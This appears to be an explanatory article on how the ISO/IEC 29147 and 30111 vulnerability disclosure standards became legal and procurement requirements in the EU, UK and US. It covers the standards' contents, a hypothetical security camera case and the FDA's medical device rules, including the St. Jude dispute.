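# How Voluntary Vulnerability Disclosure Standards Became Legal and Procurement Requirements

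## How security flaws are reported, and how a voluntary standard can become binding

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a security flaw and the organisation that makes the product (the vendor) agree that nobody will publish the details until the flaw is fixed. Two international standards describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and telling users about fixes, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps. Both started as voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 29147 addresses vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure" (ISO/IEC, 2020), and a company that ignored it broke no law.

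Since 2016, regulators, purchasing officials and legislatures in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have made different parts of this practice compulsory, using different legal methods. To understand what they did, readers need some terms from security research and from the law of technical standards.

### Finders, vendors, coordinators and users

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product or service that someone could use to breach its security. For example, a home router's login page might run a command typed into the password box because the programmer forgot to check the input. ISO/IEC describe failures to handle unexpected input safely as a common source of vulnerabilities, and trace them to coding and configuration errors, design oversights and insecure protocols. They also consider it impractical to build complex modern software with no vulnerabilities, so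 even a careful vendor should expect to hear about some.

Once somebody has noticed the router's flaw, up to four parties have a stake in what happens next:

- The finder discovers the vulnerability and may report it. Finders can be professional researchers, hobbyists, customers, other companies or governments. The 2018 edition of 29147 uses the word "reporter" for whoever notifies the vendor and gives "finder" as the historical name. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* keeps the two apart, because the person who sends the report need not be the one who made the discovery, though usually it is the same person.
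- The vendor is responsible for fixing the flaw. The ISO definition is wide enough to cover a developer, a supplier or an installer. UK and EU law use the word "manufacturer".
- The coordinator is a third party who helps finder and vendor work together. Often this is a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States has done the job since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*.
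- The user runs the product and bears the damage if an attacker gets in first. In most cases someone on the user's side also has to install the fix, and until that happens the fix protects nobody.

These parties want different things. Vendors often have reasons to prefer silence, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*. They sometimes enforce it with non-disclosure agreements. Some finders also prefer silence because they hope criminals will never notice a flaw that nobody mentions. It is hard to check whether they are right, because nobody hears about the cases that would show it. Silence also leaves users unable to protect themselves against flaws they do not know about.

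Delay is harder to judge, because some of it is legitimate. The vendor has to confirm the report, then write and test a repair, and its engineers are usually busy with other work when the report arrives. Meanwhile, the router stays open to attack. CERT/CC points out that if one person can find a vulnerability, another can as well, and that a secret is more likely to leak the more parties share it and the longer they keep it. A finder who has waited for months may be unable to tell whether the repair is difficult or the vendor is hoping the problem will go away.

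Publication, by contrast, informs users and attackers at the same moment, and if no fix exists yet, attackers may be the only ones who can act on the news. CERT/CC conclude that no formula minimises the harm in every case, and ISO/IEC hold that no single fixed process can suit every disclosure. This makes it difficult to write legislation, which has to settle at least some things in advance for everyone, such as a deadline or whom to notify.

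Three kinds of disclosure matter most here. In private disclosure, the information stays with a few parties. Either the finder and the vendor settle the matter between themselves, or the vendor fixes the flaw and warns only its own customers. CERT/CC uses the term in the second, narrower sense. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including code that demonstrates the attack, and sometimes without warning the vendor. In coordinated disclosure, the finder withholds the details while the vendor prepares a fix, and publication follows, usually after a set period.

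Coordinated disclosure grew out of dissatisfaction with both private reporting and full disclosure. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, describe how finders turned to full disclosure partly because private dealings with vendors had gone badly, and used the threat of publication to deter vendors from refusing to cooperate. But publication could harm users by revealing flaws that had no patch. Coordination with a time limit keeps some of the pressure on vendors while giving them a chance to repair the product before the flaw is made public.

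Accounts differ on whether coordinated disclosure needs an intermediary. Ruohonen and Timmers describe a finder who goes to one, typically a national CSIRT or a commercial bug bounty platform (a service companies use to pay for reports). CERT/CC treats the intermediary as optional. That account fits ISO/IEC 29147 better, since the standard mainly concerns direct dealings between vendors and reporters.

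### Who writes standards, and what "shall" means in them

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national bodies, which send experts to technical committees. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee on security techniques prepared ISO/IEC 29147.

Europe has three standards organisations. CEN covers most subjects, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications and related digital technology. CEN's members are national standards bodies, and CENELEC's are national electrotechnical committees. In 2020 their members came from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom.

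An international standard can become a European and then a national standard with no change to its text. CEN approved the 2018 edition of 29147 as a European standard on 3 May 2020, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) then reissued it as a British one. CEN's rules obliged the national bodies to adopt the text and to withdraw any conflicting national standard by November 2020. This obligation applied only to standards bodies, not to manufacturers such as router makers. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020) also warns in its opening pages that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

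The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), a document likewise imposes no obligation by itself, but legislation or a contract that refers to it can impose one.

Those drafting rules also define the verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation that the drafters consider particularly suitable without excluding other options. In 29147, for example, a vendor's disclosure policy must include a contact mechanism, while a disclosure timeline is optional. Under the standard itself, a vendor that disregards a "shall" loses only the right to claim conformity, but in an EU regulation the same word creates a legal duty.

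Drafters may include a requirement only if somebody can verify it objectively, so the rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". This probably makes the "shall" clauses easier for a legislature to borrow, because an inspector can check whether a company has published a contact address much more easily than whether it communicates well with researchers. The rules also bar drafters from writing legal or statutory requirements into a standard, so any legal force has to come from outside it.

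### Five ways a voluntary text gains force

The mildest method is to cite the standard in official guidance, which explains how a regulator expects companies to comply with an existing law but is not itself binding. The standard stays formally optional, though a company that takes a different approach may have to persuade the regulator that it works as well. The US Food and Drug Administration did this in 2016, when its guidance on medical devices already on the market referred manufacturers to 29147 and 30111.

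A court may take a standard into account even if following it is optional. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing about how standards committees should word their documents, warn that judges and contracting partners could conclude that a company knew the relevant content and had to observe it. A standard can therefore carry some legal risk before any legislation refers to it.

Governments are also large customers, and they can make a practice a condition of purchase. The condition applies only to suppliers that want the sale, and a supplier that breaks it may lose the order or face whatever remedies the contract provides. If a contract requires conformity with 29147, the buyer can enforce every "shall" in the standard. The US Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 is less direct. It restricts which connected devices federal agencies may buy, by reference to guidelines that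 Congress wanted aligned with the two ISO/IEC standards as far as practicable.

Deemed compliance, as the UK uses it, begins with a legal duty on every manufacturer in scope. The law then treats a manufacturer as having met the duty if it follows named parts of a standard or holds a named label. A maker of consumer connectable products, for instance, can meet the UK duty to publish a contact for security reports by following named provisions of 29147. Manufacturers can meet the duty another way, but following the standard avoids an argument about what the duty requires. Those that don't meet the duty either way face the penalties in the law.

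The EU's counterpart is the presumption of conformity, and it takes more machinery. It attaches only to a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. European Union rules set out the sequence:

1. The Commission sends a request that fixes the required content and a deadline.
2. The standards organisation has a month to indicate whether it accepts. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may take that decision, and only they may vote the finished text through.
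3. The organisation drafts the standard by consensus, and then it and the Commission assess the result against the request.
4. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements that it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

The presumption starts only with that last step. Authorities then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but no others. An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the product does not in fact meet those requirements. All manufacturers in scope must still meet the law's requirements, and penalties apply for missing those requirements, not for departing from the standard. EU-OSHA's *European standards*, a guide from the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that a manufacturer may choose another route but must then prove that its product meets the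 requirements. Article 27 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of connected hardware and software, applies this mechanism from 11 December 2027.

Not every European standard is a harmonised one. CEN adopted the ISO/IEC text of 29147 as a European standard in 2020, four years before the Cyber Resilience Act existed. Nobody could have requested it in support of that Act, and following it does not by itself give a manufacturer the presumption.

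Finally, a legislature can write the duty in the law's own words, copying or rephrasing a standard's language without having to mention the standard. Everyone within the law's scope must then comply or face its penalties, whatever standards bodies publish. The standard remains formally voluntary, but those companies must follow the content that the legislature took from it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, manufacturers must establish and enforce a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, as Ruohonen and Timmers report. *Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, contrasts the Act's "hard legal requirements" to report certain vulnerabilities with the voluntary information-sharing that had mostly shaped company practice until then.

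One law can combine these methods. The Cyber Resilience Act sets out the duties itself, and harmonised standards are to supply the technical detail. A manufacturer must therefore have a disclosure policy, but it has some choice in how to show that the policy is good enough.

A law can also draw heavily on a standard without citing it. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023) notes that policymakers may take terminology and frameworks from standards when they write rules, even where nobody uses those standards to assess conformity. When a statute does not name 29147, comparing its duties with the standard's clauses shows how far the two overlap, but the overlap alone does not prove that the drafters borrowed anything.

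## 2000 to 2019: Vendor practice is written into ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111

In 2000 a security researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a short set of terms for dealing with vendors. If a vendor did not answer a report within five working days, the finder was free to publish. A vendor that kept in touch could expect more time.

Two years later Steve Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake tried to turn this kind of etiquette into an internet standard. Their draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002), gave duties to finders, vendors and coordinators. It expected vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days and to try to resolve the flaw within thirty. Christey and Wysopal submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical protocols. Participants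 objected that the task force's job was to produce protocols, not rules for how people should behave, and the two withdrew the draft.

The Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software makers and security companies that included Microsoft, published its own guidelines in 2003 and a second version in 2004. The guidelines also gave vendors seven days to acknowledge a report and treated thirty days as a reasonable starting point for how long a fix should take.

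These texts agree on a good deal, including that the finder should normally go to the vendor first and that the vendor should answer promptly. None became a common standard, probably because nobody had much reason to accept another party's terms. RFPolicy set out one researcher's conditions, which he could enforce only by publishing the vulnerability. The internet draft had no institutional backing after the task force turned it down. The third text came from companies that sold software or security services, and many independent researchers suspected that it served vendors' interests. Governments and customers still had no agreed text to point vendors to.

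### One project, two standards

ISO and IEC could offer a text with wider backing. At least 75% of the national bodies casting a vote had to approve an international standard before it was published, according to the foreword of the first edition of 29147, ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014). Getting that backing took time. The proposal for the standard dates from 2005, according to iTnews' *ISO vulnerability disclosure standard now free*, and the first edition appeared on 15 February 2014. The first edition of 30111 had come out in 2013.

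Katie Moussouris and Art Manion helped edit 29147 from about 2008 and later became its co-editors. Manion worked at CERT/CC, the American disclosure coordinator. Moussouris worked for much of the drafting period at Microsoft, a very large vendor, and later founded the consultancy Luta Security.

ISO at first charged 138 Swiss francs for 29147, but agreed to a free edition after Moussouris and Manion asked for one. Moussouris told iTnews that free access would help drive adoption of both standards. The 2014 edition counts open-source projects and lone developers as vendors, and many of them would not pay to read a voluntary standard. ISO's catalogue lists the second edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), at 179 francs.

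The committee split the subject into two standards, with 29147 covering a vendor's dealings with outsiders and 30111 covering its internal work. One reason for the split is that vendors find many flaws themselves, and a single standard about disclosure by outsiders would have suited those cases badly. ISO explains that 30111 covers investigation and repair whether the source was external or one of the vendor's own security, development or testing teams.

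The two texts also have somewhat different readers. Finders and users see the results of 29147, such as the contact page and the advisory. 30111 covers the vendor's internal process, which few outsiders see but some need assurance about. Its 2013 edition, which the US standards committee INCITS reissued as *Information technology* (2014), names evaluators and consumers among its intended readers. Consumers could use it to tell vendors what practice they expected. The 2019 edition is more explicit and refers to users who want "to express procurement requirements". So the drafters expected from early on that vendors could be compelled to follow the standard, at least through purchase contracts.

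### 29147: from the first email to the advisory

A vendor first needs a way to receive reports. In the 2014 edition, ISO suggests a web form, a telephone number or an email address such as security@ followed by the company's domain. A report may include working attack code, so the vendor should offer a secure channel, such as encrypted email, and set it up before anyone needs it. The vendor should also log every report under a unique identifier. The 2014 text mostly makes recommendations, but here it uses stronger wording and states that it "shall" be possible to track each report unambiguously.

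The vendor then sends an acknowledgement, which confirms only that the report has arrived. It should do so within the period set in its own policy. ISO recommends seven calendar days, the same figure as in the 2002 draft and the 2003 guidelines. This remained a recommendation, like most of the edition's provisions, so a vendor that took three weeks did not violate the standard.

Communication should continue while the vendor investigates. The vendor decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability and tells the finder and any coordinator the result. If the report lacks detail, the vendor should ask for more before reaching a conclusion.

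Handling a vulnerability is harder when the faulty part came from another company. The 2014 edition has a separate category, the intermediate vendor, for a business that builds someone else's component into its own product. An intermediate vendor may depend on its supplier for the repair while its own customers remain exposed, and ISO acknowledges that the vendor may have to choose between warning them quickly and waiting until it can offer a solution. If the supplier's involvement causes delay, the intermediate vendor should tell the finder.

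The last step is the advisory. Vendors normally publish it with the fix, but may do so earlier, particularly if attackers are already using the flaw or people are discussing it publicly. They may release it to everyone or only to their customers. Users should be able to verify cryptographically that both the advisory and the patch are genuine, because attackers could use a forged security update to compromise their systems. The 2018 edition lists sixteen elements of an advisory, from identifiers and affected products to credit and terms of use.

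Under ISO/IEC 29147, a vendor's disclosure process should follow from a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to contact the vendor and what will happen when they do. The 2014 and 2018 editions differ most clearly in what they require of this policy. The 2014 edition listed six "minimum" topics but introduced them with "should", which made them recommendations. The 2018 edition, which European bodies reissued as ISO's *Information technology* (2020), requires a short list of content and keeps most of the earlier topics as recommendations.

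| Topic in the policy | 2014 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| How to contact the vendor | Minimum, as a "should" | Required |
| Secure communication options | Minimum, as a "should" | Recommended |
| What communication to expect | Minimum, as a "should" | Recommended |
| What to put in a report | Minimum, as a "should" | Recommended |
| What falls outside the team's work | Minimum, as a "should" | Recommended, under "scope" |
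| How the vendor tracks reports | Minimum, as a "should" | No heading of its own in the policy clause |
| Credit for the finder | Optional | Recommended, under "recognition" |
| Legal considerations | Not listed | Optional |
| Disclosure timeline | Not listed, though joint publication is optional | Optional |

The contact mechanism is therefore the only required part of the policy. The vendor decides whether to promise not to sue finders and whether to say when they may publish, although finders have often cared most about those points.

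### 30111: the organisation and the six phases

Most of 30111's provisions on organisation are meant to ensure that someone inside the company knows what to do with messages sent to its contact address. The second edition, ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), requires the vendor to develop and maintain an internal vulnerability handling policy, but nearly all its other provisions on organisation are recommendations, worded with "should".

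The internal policy is for staff and differs from the public one. It should name the departments and roles responsible for each stage, include safeguards against vulnerability details leaking before a fix exists, and set a target schedule for developing fixes. The vendor chooses the schedule, and the clause does not require the vendor to share it with outsiders.

ISO recommends that top management provide the resources and give someone the authority to make decisions. It also describes a product security incident response team, or PSIRT, which acts as the single point of contact for finders, coordinators and other vendors. The team should keep a list of contacts for every product so it can send each report only to the engineers who need it. It should also watch mailing lists, social media, forums and vulnerability databases, because some finders publish without contacting the vendor.

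Customer support and public relations should also prepare, since customers and journalists will call once the advisory is out. A small company might have one person doing all of this, which the text's wording, "role or capability", allows.

The process then runs through six phases, which the drafters of a European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act later reused. Felipe Ruiz of the security company Fluid Attacks paraphrases the middle phases in *And Don't Forget ISO/IEC 30111*, a post on Security Boulevard.

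1. In preparation, the vendor writes its policies, appoints the team and opens the contact channel, ideally before the first report.
2. In receipt, the team takes in the report and logs it. The report may come from an outsider, a colleague or something the team saw in public.
3. In verification, engineers try to reproduce the problem, look for its root cause and work out which products it affects and how severe it is. They can stop if the report duplicates an earlier one, has no security implications or concerns an obsolete product. They can also stop if the product belongs to someone else, in which case they should pass the report on. If several flaws are waiting, the vendor ranks them by possible impact, likelihood of exploitation and the number of users affected.
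4. In remediation development, the vendor prepares a full or partial repair and tests it. Speed competes with quality here. For a critical flaw the vendor may issue a quick temporary measure, or disable the affected application for a while, and do the thorough repair afterwards.
5. In release, the vendor distributes the fix, along with an advisory if users have to install something. For an online service it can simply repair its own servers and document the event.
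6. In post-release, the vendor collects feedback, corrects the fix if it turns out to be incomplete or to break something, and uses what it learned about the root cause to avoid similar flaws elsewhere.

The vendor should also monitor its process, including how quickly it responds and whether its fixes are complete. Because the vendor sets its own targets, this monitoring is mainly a management tool. Outsiders can learn from the figures only if the vendor shares them.

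### From guidelines to numbered requirements

The first editions of both standards gave "guidelines". The scope clauses of the second editions, published in October 2018 (29147) and October 2019 (30111), refer to "requirements and recommendations". The forewords list new normative provisions, which a vendor must follow to claim conformity, as a main change. ISO describes these provisions as the minimum for a working disclosure capability and summarizes them in an annex to 29147. According to its foreword, 30111 has a similar summary in Annex A, but its table of contents lists no annex between clause 8 and the bibliography.

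The older editions also had numbered clauses, such as clause 7.3 on acknowledgement in the 2014 edition. But clause 7.3 was a recommendation, so a regulator who cited it would have found it hard to enforce without first deciding to treat it as a requirement. The newer edition's numbered clauses contained requirements.

The revised 29147 also divides its text into smaller numbered clauses. The preferred contact mechanism was one item in a lettered list in 2014 and now has its own clause, 9.2.2. Clause 6.2.2 covers receiving reports, 6.2.5 covers acknowledging them, and 6.5 covers continuing communication. Similarly, the 2013 edition of 30111 put all the handling phases under one numbered heading, while the 2019 edition numbers each phase separately, from 7.1.2 to 7.1.7. A legislature can now adopt individual duties without the rest, as the UK later did when its regulations for consumer devices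 cited specific clauses of 29147.

The second editions also tied the standards to each other. In 2013 a vendor could follow 30111 without 29147, which appeared only as a related document in the bibliography. Now each standard "shall be used in conjunction with" the other. A contract that requires conformity with all of one standard therefore also requires at least some of the other, but a law that borrows only a few clauses from 29147 need not bring in 30111.

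Some definitions also changed. In 2014 a vendor was whoever developed the product or was responsible for maintaining it. Since 2018 it has been whoever "is responsible for remediating vulnerabilities". This is a useful way to identify the right company in a long supply chain, but it assumes that somebody already has that responsibility and doesn't specify where it comes from. The process description also gained preparation as a first phase, and the 2018 edition added a subclause on the embargo period, when those who know about a flaw keep the details private.

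### A flaw in a home security camera

Suppose a company sells a home security camera that lets owners watch its video on their phones. A customer notices that the camera's login page requires a password, but the separate address that delivers the video doesn't. Anyone who knows that address can watch the customer's living room.

The customer finds an email address and an encryption key on the company's security page and sends the model number, the software version and a few lines of code that open the video without a password. Two days later, the response team replies with a case number and promises an update within two weeks. It forwards the report only to its named contact in the camera division.

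By day ten an engineer has reproduced the problem. The video software comes from a chip maker that also supplies other camera brands. The company reports the flaw to the chip maker and warns the customer that the answer will take longer than it had hoped. If one brand published early, it would expose owners of the other brands' cameras, so the company also asks a national CSIRT to coordinate. ISO's later technical report, *Cybersecurity — Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* (2022), applies the same six phases to cases like this.

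The company gives the flaw a high priority because the attack is easy and could let strangers see into people's homes. Three current models contain the same code, as does a fourth that the company stopped selling years ago. The team closes the part of the case about the fourth model because the product is obsolete. For the three current models, the company temporarily switches off remote viewing through its own servers. This removes the easiest route for an attacker, though owners complain.

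The chip maker delivers corrected code on day 45. Engineers check that the video address now refuses anyone without a password, and then that the rest of the camera still works. It doesn't: motion alerts have stopped. The second attempt passes both tests. On day 60 the company releases the update, the other brands release theirs, and the company publishes an advisory with the sixteen elements in the 2018 edition:

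| Element | Entry in the camera advisory |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The company's own advisory number, and an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities |
| Date and time | Day 60, 09:00 UTC |
| Title | Video stream accessible without a password |
| Overview | Update your camera now; until you do, others may be able to see your video |
| Affected products | Three current models with software older than version 4.2 |
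| Intended audience | Owners, and the installers who look after cameras for them |
| Localization | Versions in each language in which the company sells the camera |
| Description | The camera did not check the password at the address that delivers video |
| Impact | A stranger could watch live video, but could not change settings |
| Severity | High, with a numerical score |
| Remediation | Install version 4.2; instructions follow |
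| References | The chip maker's advisory and the CSIRT's notice |
| Credit | The customer's name, after the company has asked permission |
| Contact information | The security email address |
| Revision history | First version |
| Terms of use | Anyone may copy and forward the notice |

A week later, some owners report that their cameras lose their connection after the update. The company issues version 4.3 and adds a line to the revision history. It also looks for the same missing check in its video doorbell, which uses code from the same chip maker.

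### What the standards leave open

The camera company behaved fairly well. It could have behaved a good deal worse and still have kept to the requirements of both standards. The main gaps are these:

- There are no fixed deadlines. The company took 60 days, and neither standard would have stopped it from taking 300. It sets its own target for fixes, and it need not give the finder a date for publication.
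- There is no duty to fix every confirmed flaw. The vendor has to have a policy for investigating and repairing vulnerabilities, and ISO recommends that the policy include a "best-effort commitment" to meet users' security needs. Owners of the fourth camera got nothing, because the vendor decides when a product has become obsolete. Neither text sets a minimum period during which a vendor must keep supplying security updates.
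- There is no certification scheme. A vendor can announce that it follows 29147 without anybody checking. Evaluators may use 30111 when they assess a vendor's process, but no vendor has to invite them in.
- There is no role for a regulator. The 2018 edition gives roles to users, vendors, reporters and coordinators, and mentions governments as possible reporters. If burglars had already been using the flaw to see which houses were empty, the company would have had no duty under either standard to tell an authority. The CSIRT joined only because the company asked.

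The finder's legal position is also unsettled. The customer in the example tested their own camera, but some finders probe systems that belong to other people, and a vendor may respond by threatening legal action. A disclosure policy may include a promise not to do so, but this promise is optional.

Some of these gaps were probably deliberate, since the standards cover everything from a hobbyist's software library to a hospital system, and a strict text would have had a harder time winning approval from 75% of national bodies. But a government that wanted deadlines, lasting support or reports to an authority could not get them just by making the two standards compulsory, and would have to write those duties itself.

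### Adoption in Europe and the revision opened in 2025

CEN approved 29147 and 30111 as European standards on the same day in May 2020 without changing either, according to CEN's *Information technology* (2020). A joint CEN and CENELEC committee on cybersecurity and data protection took over the texts, according to BSI.

The American versions lagged behind ISO's for a time. The 2018 edition of 29147 became an American National Standard on 24 October 2019, according to the title page of INCITS's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019). INCITS reaffirmed the 2013 edition of 30111 in 2019, the same year ISO replaced it.

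ISO reviewed 29147 in 2024 and confirmed it without change. Governments had by then drawn on the standards when they wrote rules, and a year later the working group responsible for both standards recommended revising them, partly because of such rules. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025) records the group's decisions at a meeting in Kunming, China. The group wrote that disclosure had changed "from an optional function to a mandatory process", and cited legislation, government requirements, customer demand and pressure through supply chains. A companion document, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 LIAISON STATEMENT TO CCUF Kunming September 2025* (2025), names three EU laws: the Cybersecurity Act, the NIS2 Directive on the security of important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act.

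On 26 September 2025, ISO marked both 29147 and 30111 as standards to be revised. The new 29147 project followed on 8 October. For its scope, the working group proposed replacing "vendors" with "everyone" and kept the 2018 edition's reference to choosing to practise disclosure. The registered version, ISO's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, also drops that reference and applies to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure".

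By March 2026, editors were combining ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 into a single document numbered 30111, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 LIAISON STATEMENT TO CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026). The working group's plan from the same meeting, *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), lists a new text of 30111 but none of 29147. The editors were asked to deliver that text by 12 June, and experts to comment by 31 July. The German standards body plans to adopt the result as a European standard, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity*.

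A merger would probably change the clause numbers, which is awkward for any law that cites them. A reference to a dated edition still refers to that edition after ISO has withdrawn it, until somebody amends the law. There is some time to prepare, because in Kunming ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 scheduled publication for 1 December 2028, almost a year after the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on presumption of conformity begin to apply.

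## 2016 to 2023: Medical device rules in the United States move from guidance to statute

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review many medical devices before they can be sold in the United States. In 2016 the FDA advised manufacturers to practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Since 2023, manufacturers applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan that includes such disclosure. Medical devices were the first sector in which the practice went from advice to a condition of sale.

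### What the FDA advised in 2016

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices that contain software and are already on the market, including old ones. Its recommendations are not binding.

The FDA recommended that manufacturers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and acknowledge each report to its sender. In an appendix, it added that they should acknowledge reports "within a specified time frame", but it gave no number. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 had suggested seven days. The FDA also recommended a consistent process for receiving and handling reports from any source. It referred manufacturers to ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 for details, noting that it had "recognized" both standards and that they "may be a useful resource".

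Under a 1997 act, the FDA recognizes standards by placing them on a list, and manufacturers can use the listed standards to satisfy parts of a premarket application, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*, a notice updating that list, refers to manufacturers "who elect to declare conformity", so declaring conformity is voluntary. Recognition probably made little difference to disclosure in 2016, because the guidance dealt with devices already on sale, for which a manufacturer often has no application to support.

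### Relief from reporting

Under a regulation known as part 806, manufacturers must promptly report certain corrections and removals of devices to the FDA. Whether they must report a security fix depends on the risk to patients.

A manufacturer considers how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, then classes the risk as controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled. Only physical injury, damage to health or death counts as patient harm. In one of the FDA's examples, a misconfigured database lets an intruder read patients' records but not change them, and the manufacturer can treat the risk as controlled.

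Manufacturers generally need not report fixes for controlled risks under part 806. In its FDA news release on the draft guidance, the agency said that most security fixes were routine updates of this kind. Uncontrolled risks are reportable, but the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the requirement if the manufacturer met four conditions:

1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
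2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers and users, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for the repair.
3. Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, it fixes it, checks that the change works and distributes the fix.
4. It actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO), a body through which companies exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, and gives that body its notices to customers.

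The January 2016 draft gave manufacturers 30 days to notify users and to change the device or put other protections in place, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*. The final version kept the 30-day deadline for notifying users but allowed 60 days for the fix. In some cases, a protection outside the device, such as a hospital firewall, could serve as the long-term solution.

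A set of FDA slides lists "Incentivize the 'right' behavior" among the guidance's principles. The guidance added the deadlines and the sharing body to the ISO/IEC model. The four conditions do not mention a disclosure policy, but elsewhere in the guidance the FDA offers the relief to companies that also "follow other recommendations", so it is unclear whether a company without such a policy could claim it.

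In one of the FDA's examples, a researcher tells a manufacturer that a hardcoded password could let an unauthorised person reprogram its implanted heart device. The manufacturer distributes a tested emergency patch within 60 days, but must still report the correction because it does not take part in an ISAO. In another example, an attack may have contributed to a patient's death. The manufacturer must then report the correction however quickly it acts, and must also file a separate report about the harm.

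The FDA could also use existing law. If a manufacturer does not fix an uncontrolled risk, the agency may treat the device as violating the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### The St. Jude Medical dispute

While the guidance was still a draft, a security start-up called MedSec found flaws in pacemakers, defibrillators and related equipment made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls. Muddy Waters then published a report on them, as Anderson recounts in *FDA Confirms Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical Devices*. According to NetSec.news' *Final Cybersecurity Guidance on Medical Devices Issued by FDA*, the report claimed that some devices lacked even basic protections, and St. Jude denied the allegations.

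In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that a hacker could gain remote access to St. Jude devices, though it had no reports of harm to patients (Fortune, 2017). The announcement came five months after Muddy Waters went public with its claims, according to Pharmafile's *FDA warns that St. Jude's heart devices could be hacked* (2017). St. Jude, which Abbott Laboratories had just bought, released a patch for Merlin@home, the home monitor that lets doctors track an implant's performance. A government advisory now hosted by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, credits MedSec with identifying a flaw in the monitor and states that an outside research firm verified the fix.

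Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, told the press that St. Jude would not have fixed the flaws "had we not gone public", according to HIPAA Journal. Nobody can test that claim, because the findings were made public, but Block was right that the flaws were real. He also said that larger problems remained, including a universal code that could let hackers control the implants. MedSec's chief executive agreed that some of the remaining flaws were serious, RAPS reported. Abbott made further repairs in August 2017, when it issued new pacemaker firmware to address flaws that MedSec had found, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017).

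The case against this kind of disclosure is also strong. Patients learned from a firm that stood to gain from the alarm that their implants might be vulnerable to attack, months before a patch was available. The FDA advised them to keep using the devices because the health benefits outweighed the security risk.

The FDA's guidance could not have prevented the dispute, because it made recommendations to manufacturers and imposed no duties on finders. Even a company with a good contact page could first hear of a flaw from a short seller. At most, the guidance could give finders more reason to expect an answer if they contacted the company. St. Jude's record against the new deadlines was mixed. RAPS reported an assessment that the company's work on the remaining flaws was "consistent" with the guidance, but the first patch took five months. If the 60-day deadline had applied from August 2016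 and the risk was uncontrolled, that would have been too late for the reporting relief.

### Section 524B: the plan becomes compulsory

Congress made disclosure planning a legal duty on 29 December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on 29 March 2023. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes advice on cybersecurity info to include in device submissions* traces it to the PATCH Act, a bill that passed as part of a large spending law.

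The duty applies to anyone who submits a "cyber device" to the FDA through one of five premarket routes. The most common is the 510(k) notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another is premarket approval, which is for the highest-risk devices. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

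The FDA reads the second part of that definition broadly. Under *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance on applications, a USB port is enough to meet it, even if technicians only use the port briefly for servicing. The FDA reasons that somebody may eventually connect the device, whether or not its maker intended that.

The applicant has to do three main things:

- File a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities and exploits after the device goes on sale, "including coordinated vulnerability disclosure and related procedures".
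- Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and make updates and patches available.
- Provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones.

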